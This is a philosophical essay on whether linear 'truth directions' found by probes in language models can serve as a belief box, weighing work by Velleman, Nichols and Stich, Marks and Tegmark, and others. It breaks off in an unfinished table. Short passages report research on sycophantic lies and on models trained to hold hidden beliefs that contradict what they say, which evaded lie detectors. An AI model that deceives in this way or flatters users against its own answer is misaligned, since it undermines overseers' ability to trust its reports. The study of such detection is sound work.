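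In *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, Steglich-Petersen (2013) doubts that a norm can explain transparency, because transparency is too invariable to come from following one. In 2006 he had defended an explanation by an aim instead. He argued that a mind might regulate its beliefs quite loosely overall, but that anyone consciously deliberating about what to believe necessarily adopts the aim of getting the truth and, as far as she can tell, follows only that aim. By 2013 he still favoured explaining belief by an aim but had come to think that both sides expected too much of the concept of belief. Philosophers seriously dispute whether truth is the only thing that matters to what one should believe, so merely having the concept can hardly make it impossible to act on other considerations. He finds that he can ask whether he would be happier if he believed in life after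 death, and even conclude that he would be, but he can't acquire the belief that way. Much the same restriction applies to someone trying to settle whether a claim is true without thinking about belief at all, and he takes this to show that the two cases need a common explanation.

In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that belief brings any norms with it, partly because they think a truth norm could never guide anyone. Suppose the norm is to believe that it is raining if and only if it is raining. To apply it, a woman must first find out whether it is raining, and by then she already has the belief she wanted guidance on.

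Steglich-Petersen, in *The No Guidance Argument*, replies by imagining a rival norm on which people ought to believe whatever is pleasant. Someone who accepted that norm would examine her feelings, while someone who accepted the truth norm would look out of the window, and they could end up with different beliefs. So the truth norm can affect what people believe by settling which question they ask. The reply is fair but limited, because Steglich-Petersen himself doubts that anyone could form a belief directly because it was pleasant. If nobody can, the truth norm forbids something people could never do. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, holds that belief has no special norms and that any valid prescriptions about it come from general considerations, such as moral or personal value.

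### Wishes, phobias and delusions

The heavy caffeine users in Ziva Kunda's experiment had beliefs about caffeine, even if their wishes had distorted those beliefs, so an account based on truth-regulation has to allow for a good deal of interference. Velleman answered that something can be diverted from the truth only if it already tends towards the truth, as a biased belief does, unlike a fantasy. Other mechanisms may even tend to make a belief false, provided that mechanisms that regulate it for truth also act on it.

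Self-deception is harder, because it may be unclear which attitude the person has. Shah and Velleman describe a man who says he believes that his cough is nothing serious. He sees no doctor and goes out in the cold lightly dressed, but he keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer. They suggest that he is acting on an assumption he doesn't quite believe. They also describe a man who says he is only assuming the worst about his medical tests to prepare himself, yet shows no interest in getting the results. They suspect that he really believes the news will be bad. In both cases they judge by whether he is still checking. This test is sensible but unreliable, because the man who ignores his results may be avoiding them out of fear, as people who deceive themselves often do.

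Sometimes a person reaches a conclusion but doesn't believe it. A nervous passenger may reason correctly that her plane won't crash and find that she still believes it will. Shah and Velleman treat her belief that it will crash as irrational and controlled by a phobia.

Tamar Gendler would describe some cases of this kind differently. She uses the word "alief" for a habitual or innate tendency to respond to how things appear, which can persist despite all the evidence. Her example is a man who is completely convinced that the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon is safe, but trembles and can't make himself walk out on it. If an alief stops him, his reaction needn't count against the rule that beliefs respond to evidence. Glüer and Wikforss don't think this saves the rule. If his alief explains an intentional action in the way a belief would, it is hard to tell from an irrational belief. If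 it works quite differently, it is no longer clear that the action it explains is intentional.

Delusions are the extreme case. Velleman said that a man who "believes" he is Napoleon has a fantasy rather than a belief about who he is, and that we use the word figuratively. Glüer and Wikforss agree that there must be a limit to how irrational a belief can be, but they don't think the mechanism behind a state determines whether it is a belief. They imagine a "wild man" whose states respond to no evidence, have no logical connection with one another and make no sense of anything he does. If those states came from a system that was designed to follow the truth but had completely broken down, Velleman's account would seem to count them as beliefs. A pure norm account would have a similar result, because a man can be bound by a norm he never obeys. It would be more natural to say that the wild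 man has no beliefs.

### The quiz contestant and the detective

Owens uses guessing to show that belief has no aim in the ordinary sense. He imagines a quiz contestant who will win $1 million if she correctly answers whether the earth's population is above 7 billion. She has no idea, but she loses nothing by guessing, so she says yes. Her guess is sensible, and she makes it in order to be right, but it would not be reasonable for her to believe the answer.

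If believing also had truth as its purpose, people should weigh that purpose against their other purposes, as the contestant does. Owens thinks it absurd to suggest that believers simply care more than guessers about avoiding mistakes, since no sane person would rather avoid a false belief about the population than have even a 0.1 per cent chance of a million dollars. Yet a rational contestant will guess and stay agnostic. Nor can she make herself believe something by reflecting that she has considered the matter for long enough, although a stamp collector can decide to buy a stamp on those grounds.

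This is a strong argument against the idea that believers literally pursue a goal, but its force is less clear if the aim belongs to a mechanism. Owens objects that a mechanism's failures wouldn't explain why the person it is inside is irrational, unless she shares its aim. That objection concerns why people should obey the norms of evidence. A mechanism could distinguish belief from supposition without giving anyone a reason to obey those norms.

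Guesses still need to be told apart from beliefs. Shah and Velleman don't discuss the objection at length, but they ask whether guessing is an act or a lasting state. If it is an act, the contestant's guess is over once she has made it, whereas a belief lasts and keeps responding to evidence. However, Shah and Velleman also say that beliefs often begin with an act of judgement, which has truth as its literal aim. Owens could ask why the prize can bring about a guess but not a judgement, and Shah and Velleman don't answer that question.

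To work out where a stolen necklace is hidden, a detective might assume that the butler took it. If the hospital then confirms that he spent the whole night there, she drops the assumption at once, just as she would have dropped a belief. Shah and Velleman say that people keep an assumption only while it serves their purposes, whether or not it is true. That fits a mathematician who assumes that there is a greatest prime number so that he can refute it. But the detective's purpose is to find the thief, so her assumption stops being useful when she learns that it is false.

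Shah and Velleman have a separate account of hypotheses, which covers the detective who supposes that the butler is guilty. She may hold a false hypothesis while she is testing it, and does something incorrect only if she keeps it once it is evidently false. So if the butler is innocent, a detective who believed him guilty was mistaken from the start, while one who merely supposed it made no mistake. This captures the difference well, but it depends on the norm of correctness. Without appealing to that norm, we can still point out that she took up the supposition before she had any evidence for it, and might as easily have begun with the cook. She also keeps looking, and wouldn't arrest the butler yet.

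Shah and Velleman think that in less clear cases a person has some freedom to choose whether to count an attitude as a belief. A woman who adds a long column of figures and gets 1,234 may say that she suspects this is the total but won't believe it until she has checked. If she had to use the total straight away, she would use 1,234. Once she decides to stop checking, she can count it as a belief. On their view, to call an attitude a belief is partly to commit oneself to judging it by its truth, which is not a way of describing it. A scholar who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary may find that no fact settles whether this is a belief or a useful fantasy that spurs him to work. Such cases seem awkward for anyone who hopes to find the difference between belief and fantasy in the mind, but Shah and Velleman see no reason to doubt that truth-regulated acceptance exists, and they say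 it is probably what psychologists who study belief are studying.

The handout attributes another difficult case to Rosen. A history teacher asks a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student tries to imagine only what really happened, so her imagining aims at the truth, but it doesn't become belief. The handout suggests on Velleman's behalf that she is only forming mental pictures and not accepting any claims. That seems doubtful, since she can surely imagine that the Prussians are about to arrive. A better answer is that she guides her imagining by what she already believes about the battle, and only those beliefs respond directly to the evidence.

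### The lawyer's premise

People also rely on claims in earnest without believing them. A lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty may take his innocence as given for months, choosing witnesses on that basis and looking for an innocent explanation for the fingerprints. Michael Bratman called this attitude "acceptance in a context". L. Jonathan Cohen similarly distinguished belief from acceptance, by which he meant a policy of treating a claim as a premise. Both used the word differently from Velleman, for whom every belief is an acceptance.

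Regulation by truth explains the lawyer's case very well. If a colleague shows her a damning photograph, she becomes more confident that her client did it, but she keeps assuming his innocence in her work. She drops that assumption when he changes his plea or the trial ends.

Shah and Velleman cite Bratman for the claim that at least one attitude other than belief has the same motivational role as belief. In the lawyer's office, her premise that her client is innocent does motivate her more or less as a belief would. Outside the office, she wouldn't ask him to look after her house, as she might if she believed him innocent. For Bratman, what it is reasonable to accept can vary between contexts in a way that reasonable belief doesn't, so the lawyer can accept her client's innocence only at work without changing her belief about him when she leaves.

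Nichols and Stich could explain her without adding another part to the mind. The Possible World Box would hold the premise that he is innocent and give her conditional beliefs, such as that if he were innocent, someone else must have been in the house. She would combine these with a real desire to defend him. On this account, her premise doesn't motivate her as a belief would, even in the office, because she acts on true beliefs about what his innocence would involve.

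### Regulation as part of a functional role

Nichols and Stich distinguish belief from pretence partly by where each comes from. Truth-regulation adds to this part of belief's functional role what keeps a belief in place and what removes it. Glüer and Wikforss similarly think the most promising account of belief uses its whole role, including the evidence that gives rise to it, the actions it helps explain and the further beliefs it provides reasons for. That account would exclude the wild man and count the swampman as a believer.

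Velleman's theory competes with Nichols and Stich's only over action, so someone who rejects his elephant can still accept what he says about regulation.

The two theories need some adjustment to fit together, because in Nichols and Stich's theory the mind revises pretence as well as belief. The child at the tea party stops pretending that the green cup is full when she sees the experimenter turn it over. She responds to what she sees and reasons correctly from it while pretending, so neither of these can be what makes a state a belief. But she revises her pretence to fit what would have happened if there had been tea. If someone showed her that the other cup was dry inside, she would have no reason to stop pretending that it was full, whereas a child who believed there was tea in it would change her mind.

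## How general is a truth direction across different subject matter?

A truth direction is a good counterpart to belief only if it works on many subjects. Researchers test this by computing a direction from sentences about one topic and trying it on sentences about another. Their results depend on the model, the layer, the kind of sentence and, to some extent, how they compute the direction.

### Two ways to compute a direction

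Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favour the simplest method. They average the activations of the true sentences, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation for the true sentences, μ₋ is the average for the false ones, and θ is the truth direction. To score a new activation x, they multiply each of its numbers by the number in the same position in θ and add up the products, which is written θ·x. If they first subtract the average activation of all their sentences from x, a positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false".

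A more common method is the logistic probe. It has a direction w, and it turns the score w·x into a probability that the sentence is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

A computer finds w by making repeated small adjustments to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))) over the training sentences, where y is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The log term for a sentence is close to zero when the score w·x is large and has the right sign, and it grows when the sign is wrong. Researchers usually add a small penalty for large weights.

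Take four made-up activations of two numbers each, which average to zero:

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (0, 4) | Score along (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 12 | 4 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (−2, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (2, −1) | −4 | −4 |
| Lima is in France (false) | (−2, −3) | −12 | −4 |

The true sentences average (0, 2) and the false ones (0, −2), so the difference of means is (0, 4). This direction classifies all four sentences correctly, but it gives "Paris is in France" three times the score of "Lima is in Peru", because the choice of city affects the second number as well as the first. A logistic probe with no penalty for large weights turns towards (−1, 2), which cancels the effect of the city and leaves the widest gap between true and false. With w = (−0.5, 1), the probe gives each true sentence a 0.88 probability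 of being true and each false one 0.12.

Marks and Tegmark think this adjustment can make a logistic probe a worse guide to how the model represents truth. In the example, changing "Paris is in Peru" to "Paris is in France" moves the activation by exactly (0, 4). A step along (−1, 2) would make a sentence look truer, but also more like a sentence about Lima. The two directions are still close, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, on a scale where 1 means they coincide, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite.

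Neither direction has to be related to truth. In both true sentences, the city is also associated with the country, and if the second number measures only that association, "Paris is not in Peru" will score as false even though it is true.

### The trouble with "not"

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without telling the probe which sentences were true. They used pairs of opposed statements, such as a sentence and its negation, and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p₁ and p₂, made this quantity small:

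(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. In their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) report that the probe's accuracy was often above 80 per cent, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. But it was 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as the GPT and Llama series.

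Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using plain factual sentences and their negations. The probes met Burns's two conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035, so they were mostly detecting the word "not". A better procedure might have prevented this, but consistency alone couldn't single out truth, because the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't, also add up to 1.

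Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) had instead used 6,084 labelled sentences on six topics. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, where the probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes too. The probes did well on scientific facts, but their accuracy on negated versions of those facts was only 37 to 41 per cent. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent.

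A score of 37 per cent is worse than guessing, so the probes were picking up something that tended to point the wrong way once a sentence contained "not". Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They proposed that a model has a general truth direction, g, and a second direction, p, that reverses in negated sentences. In a simplified version, a true plain sentence has the activation g + p and a true negated one has g − p, while false sentences have the opposite activations. A probe that has seen only plain sentences will point along g + p. Its score for a true negated sentence is then

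(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

where |g| and |p| are the lengths of the two directions. If p is longer than g, the probe gets every negated sentence wrong, and if they are equally long, it can't tell true negated sentences from false ones. Training on both kinds of sentence solves the problem, because the average of g + p and g − p is g. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built separated simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

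Poulis and colleagues found all three stages within Llama-3.1-8B. Their study, like most later ones, reports AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and completely reversed sorting gives 0. From the fourth layer to the tenth, probes trained on plain sentences about cities sorted other plain sentences almost perfectly but scored about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for much more of the difference between true and false sentences than the general one did. The two were about equal by layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in the middle layers. Anyone who looked only at an early layer would conclude that this model had no general truth direction.

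The choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used three of the last nine layers. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the cause was the sentences, some of which were ambiguous. They wrote simpler ones about cities, translations and numbers, and their probes transferred well from cities to negated translations. They also found that transfer depends on the model's size. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, sentences comparing numbers grouped by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion version, both forms separated in the same direction.

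### More capable models, more general directions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of the model, and that simple probes are good enough when the model represents truth consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on plain sentences and tested them on the negations of those sentences, using six topics and eight models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

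The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe could pass by barely beating chance. They also took their activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. In a version of the same model, Poulis and colleagues found the general and reversing directions about equally strong at that layer. A later layer might have given better results on the two topics where the probes failed.

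Bao and colleagues ran their other tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple sentences also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the topics. The probes also transferred from statements to questions paired with answers, including trivia questions and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When five worked examples came before an MMLU question, the probes did about as well with three of the examples wrong as with all five right. Their output seems to have depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, not on the examples before it.

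The practical gain was modest. The model answered 55 per cent of the trivia questions correctly. The best probe accepted about four-fifths of its answers, and 64 per cent of those were correct.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found a similar trend with capability across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Two activation probes and two other lie detectors all worked better on more capable models when a prompt caused the lying. But Cooney also trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these. So a direction that works on many topics can still fail when a model says false things because of its training rather than a prompt.

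### Right answers are a different subject

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) published *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* in the same month as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained logistic probes on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, using three models, chiefly Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes for two sets of trivia questions were similar, with a cosine above 0.7, and each worked on the other's questions. Most other pairs had a cosine below 0.5 and transferred poorly. A probe trained on six sets didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate directions.

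However, Azizian and colleagues trained these probes to predict whether the model's own answers were right, which is different from detecting what the model believes. Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia usually believes it, so a device that read her beliefs perfectly would not detect the mistake. A probe that catches such mistakes may be detecting hesitation or signs that a calculation has gone wrong, and there is no reason for these to look the same in biology and arithmetic. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against a universal error detector than against a direction that marks what a model takes to be true.

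A more recent paper, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), compares the directions for correct answers on school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In five models, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was at most 0.31, and usually much closer to zero.

Ying and colleagues show why the cosine between two probes can mislead. Suppose one probe points along (1, 3) and another along (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first number in the model's activations has a thousand times the variance of the second, the second hardly affects the scores, and the probes agree about nearly every sentence. Weighting each number by its variance raises the cosine to 0.98. In the large Llama model they studied, activations have 8,192 numbers but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The weighted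 cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56).

However, some probes do transfer badly, so differences in geometry don't explain all the failures. Ying and colleagues' probes worked across their five types of truth, from definitions to fiction, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. They conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one type of sentence may not find it.

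That conclusion is stronger for the five types of truth than for sycophantic lies. Suppose the true and false sentences on one topic have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those on another have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe along (1, 1) sorts both topics perfectly, even though they share no truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found signs of this, since a probe trained on all seven sets of questions worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. A probe's success on a topic it wasn't trained on is much better evidence of a shared direction, and there is such evidence for the five types of truth. Ying and colleagues also found directions that work for only one type, so a model can have both general and specialised truth directions.

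How well a truth direction transfers depends on the difficulty of the statements as well as their topic. Poulis and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, a direction learned from sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false in simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. But the directions worked poorly on statements that took several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the same kind of statement with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82.

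We should expect some of this even of a creature with a belief box, because a person who reads that sentence at normal speed without counting the cities has no belief about it yet. But the score of 0.82 suggests that the model had at least partly computed the answer and that the easier probe failed to detect it.

### What a probe may track instead

A direction can work on many subjects by tracking a property that usually accompanies truth, instead of truth itself. Likelihood is an obvious candidate, because language models learn by predicting text. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability Llama-2-70B gave a sentence correlated with the sentence's truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. Negated sentences help separate likelihood from truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence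 false. For negated translations the correlation was −0.89, so a probe that tracked likelihood would get most of them wrong, but Marks and Tegmark's probe did well.

As a second control, they trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes couldn't accurately separate true statements from false ones. In an earlier version of their paper, they also added each direction to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's activations while it judged false translations. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called the false translations true as confidently as it did correct ones. The difference-of-means direction from plain and negated city sentences scored 0.85, and the one from likely and unlikely text scored 0.68. They describe the second effect as much smaller, which is true of their logistic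 probes (0.37 and 0.05) but hardly true of the difference-of-means directions. Likelihood can't explain how their probes classify sentences, but it may still be confounded with whatever makes the model answer "true".

Common opinion is harder to rule out as what a truth direction tracks, because nearly all the facts in the training sentences are widely believed. Azaria and Mitchell even labelled as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly correct. Marks and Tegmark say they can't distinguish truth from what people generally believe, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap of the two.

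Popular misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, are the natural control for whether a truth direction tracks opinion. If the directions for school science questions and popular misconceptions were unrelated, the science direction might be tracking opinion. But in three of the five models in *Correctness Is a Direction*, the directions for science and biology were also nearly unrelated to each other, so this comparison can't show whether the science direction tracks opinion.

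For a belief box, it also matters why a direction follows popular opinion. The model might share the popular view, in which case its belief box should contain popular errors. A more serious problem would be a direction that marked what people think, whether or not the model agreed. The most useful test sentences would be popular errors that the model reliably corrects when asked about them. If the direction still marked these errors as true, it would be tracking other people's opinions.

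As the first section described, wording alone doesn't explain the probes' success. A probe also can't find a "truth direction" in just any large set of numbers. When Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and retrained their probes on sentences about animals, the scores fell from a perfect 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

### One format for many contents

In capable models, at least one direction sorts simple statements by something close to truth, whether they concern cities, arithmetic or fictional creatures. This supports the comparison with a belief box, because a belief box must hold many different contents in the same way.

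But a common format isn't specifically evidence of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. He can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. A probe could likewise be accurate even if what it detects plays no part in what the model does. Adding the city direction did change how Llama judged translations. But Ying and colleagues found that moving a model's activations along the most general direction they identified made its answers slightly worse, while specialised directions improved them.

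Even if a truth direction generalises across subjects and the model uses it, the direction might not represent belief. On Nichols and Stich's theory, pretence and belief share a single code, so a mind's suppositions should be as uniform across subjects as its beliefs. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that Paris is in Peru, that 37 plus 15 is 60 and that salmon are mammals takes the same attitude to all three claims without believing any of them.

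## What would a truth direction have to do to serve as a belief box?

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The better a representation meets them, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief. But a representation could meet all four without separating what a model believes from what it supposes. Nichols and Stich's theory suggests further tests.

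### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Accuracy means that a probe's readings of the representation are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well, and true beliefs would do that. They compare attributing beliefs to a model with interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but we don't assume the same about monetary policy. A direction that sorted plain factual sentences into true and false no better than chance would fail this requirement, even if its readings were consistent.

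A model trained entirely on false text could fail the accuracy requirement even if it drew reasonable conclusions from its training, like a person deceived by a demon. Yet it would be natural to say that the model had false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead, but chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. They allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially made data.

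Coherence means that the readings fit together. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give the negation a low one, and the same measurement method should work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Equivalent wordings should also get the same reading. A representation would fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false, because nobody could say how the model took the two to be arranged. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, a model shouldn't be confident both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, although nobody knows which it is.

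A model would fail the uniformity requirement if it represented truth along a single line in activation space but reversed the line's direction between subjects, so that a high score meant "true" for cities and "false" for animals. The model would still track truth piecemeal, but Herrmann and Levinstein say they require uniformity partly because researchers couldn't do much with a representation that lacked it. Nichols and Stich don't require it, since they allow systematic differences among the states in one box. A lack of uniformity would therefore count more against a truth direction than against a belief box.

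The use requirement is that the model draws on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imaginary experiment. Someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation they changed. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation seems to fail the requirement, even if a probe can use it to tell true claims from false ones perfectly.

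This requirement is the hardest to test. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, they know that the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on other things in the model, such as what it is trying to do. True beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform someone or deceive her, but it would write very different things in each case.

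### How models have scored

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four requirements. They trained simple probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are the units within a layer that move information between tokens.

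Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, because pushing their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate across the models. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent from one subject to another, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as uniformity. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, a less demanding version of the view that a belief is a functional role.

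The result on use is valuable because Ying and colleagues had found that pushing activations along their most general direction made a model's answers slightly worse. A probe trained on many subjects may be combining several unrelated directions, so the result on uniformity should be interpreted more cautiously.

Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. But Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model may answer a factual question the same way every time, yet stop giving that answer after only mild interference from the context. Repeating an answer is therefore weak evidence of a settled belief. They propose also checking whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

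### A state that meets all four requirements

A model's truth direction might mark whatever holds in the situation the text sets up, as the first section suggested. When the text gives no premise, that situation is normally the actual world.

This direction would count as accurate, because researchers usually test accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is in France" with no text before them. Even after "Suppose that the house is on fire", it would get most facts right, since the supposition leaves most facts unchanged. It would be coherent, because in any fully specified situation either a claim or its negation holds. It could be uniform, if the model marked claims on every subject in the same way. The model could also use it. If someone asked the model to suppose that umbrellas dissolve in the rain, it would presumably recommend the newspaper over an umbrella, as it would if it believed that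 umbrellas dissolve.

Since coherence can't exclude such a direction, Herrmann and Levinstein turn to accuracy and use. Accuracy would rule out a direction that tracked truth in one fixed world other than our own, such as one where Paris is in Peru, because the direction would misclassify some ordinary sentences about cities. But accuracy doesn't help if the direction tracks truth in whatever world the text describes.

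Probability theory shows why a reading taken at one moment can't settle the matter. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns that E is true should change her probability for any other claim A from P₀(A) to

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her house is on fire, and a 0.9 per cent chance that it is on fire and the hall is filling with smoke. If she learns that there is a fire, her probability for smoke should rise to 0.9 / 1, or 90 per cent. She should use the same figure if she only supposes that there is a fire while planning her escape. The same formula gives her probability for every other claim, so a perfect reading of her probabilities wouldn't show whether she was learning or supposing. The two differ in whether she leaves the house and in what happens to her probability for smoke afterwards. Once she stops supposing,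 it falls back to about 1 per cent (if the hall rarely fills with smoke for any other reason). If she has learned that there is a fire, it stays at 90 per cent until she gets more evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require any particular relation between a model's beliefs at different times, partly because researchers have few ways to measure this. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it is hard to tell belief from supposition without such a requirement.

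They could answer that the requirement of use already excludes the imaginary direction, because suppositions don't share the role appropriate for belief. That is a fair reading of their words, but the existing tests of use check only whether changing a representation changes what the model does, and a supposition could pass them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method as comparing a candidate state with a list of functions typical of belief, desire or intention. To separate belief from supposition, the list for belief has to include a function that suppositions don't have.

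### Standing beliefs and passing scores

Even a direction that met a stricter test of use would not store beliefs the way a belief box does. The belief that Socrates was an Athenian stays in a person's Belief Box while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. Nichols and Stich don't require the stored representation to resemble a sentence, so a list of numbers could qualify. But a truth direction yields a score only while the model processes text about Socrates, and the score doesn't carry over to the next conversation. If a model has standing beliefs, they are presumably in its parameters, which stay the same between conversations, and the direction shows only how those beliefs apply to the text it is processing.

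This makes the umbrella experiment harder than it looks, because the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" isn't in the prompt, so the model never computes an activation for it that researchers could shift. Marks and Tegmark's experiment avoided this problem only because the model was judging a statement in its prompt. A person's belief about umbrellas leads her to take one without anyone stating the belief, and a convincing test of a belief box would check for that sort of effect.

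### A score for every sentence

A belief box contains some claims and leaves out others. Someone with no opinion about the number of stars in the Milky Way has neither "it is even" nor "it is odd" in her belief box. But a truth direction θ gives every activation x a score θ·x, including the activations for either claim about the stars and for "Please shut the door".

Defining the box as the sentences that score above some threshold is a problem because scores don't depend only on how confident a model is. In the made-up example in the previous section, "Paris is in France" scored three times as high as "Lima is in Peru" because of the choice of city. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that researchers could also check sentences like the one about the stars, on which no model could reasonably hold a firm belief. A good probe should give these sentences middling probabilities. Researchers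 can also train a probe to answer "neither". These changes would bring a direction closer to a box, but a middling probability might mean either that the evidence is balanced or that the model has no view.

A child at Leslie's tea party believes that a cup is empty while pretending that it is full. A single direction gives "the cup is full" only one score at a time, so it can't represent both attitudes by itself. To keep both, a model would need something else to mark or select them. Steele and colleagues' router does roughly this when it selects whether a model answers from reality or from a character's belief.

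### Judging a sentence and believing it

A model may mark a sentence as true without taking the world to be that way. Similarly, an examiner marking a test on astrology can tick "Leo is ruled by the Sun" without believing it, because her tick means that the sentence is right by the standards of the subject. Schouten and colleagues use the term "truth-value judgment" in their title, which is more cautious than "belief". *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues more generally that the standard of correctness for a model's internal states is how well they help it model text, not whether they are true of the world, so they can't be beliefs as they stand.

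The examiner does believe that the sentence is correct in astrology. In *Imagining Stories*, Van Leeuwen similarly distinguishes imagining that something happened from believing that it happened in the story. He thinks readers do both, and that we need both to explain how they react to fiction.

If a model marks "the cup is full" as true after someone has asked it to suppose so, it may be marking the longer claim that the cup is full *on that supposition*, which is true and reasonable to believe. A high score for a supposed sentence therefore doesn't prove that the model has confused supposing with believing. Researchers need to make clear which claim each test sentence expresses, for example by starting some with "In fact" and others with "On that assumption".

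### Signatures of a separation

Imagine a woman who has two separate conversations with an AI travel assistant that can book taxis and has no information about her flight. In one she writes, "My flight leaves at nine." In the other she writes, "Suppose my flight leaves at nine." If the assistant separates supposition from belief as Nichols and Stich think people do, their theory suggests several ways the two conversations should differ or be alike.

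Their claim that pretence and belief share a code implies that one method of reading should work on both. Their claim about quarantine implies that the supposition shouldn't change what the assistant takes to be the case. But the assistant should be able to reason from the supposition with the help of what it already believes, for instance that passengers should arrive two hours before a flight. The UpDater should remove only what conflicts with the premise. (When Stich's doctor told him that President Kennedy had been killed, he had to revise a large number of beliefs at once, and supposing the same thing should produce similar revisions within the supposition.)

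Belief and supposition should also affect action differently, since a supposition affects what a person does only through her conditional beliefs. When she stops supposing, her beliefs should be much as they were before, except that she now remembers what she supposed.

| Signature | What a probe would show if it held | What a probe would show if it failed |
|---|---|---|
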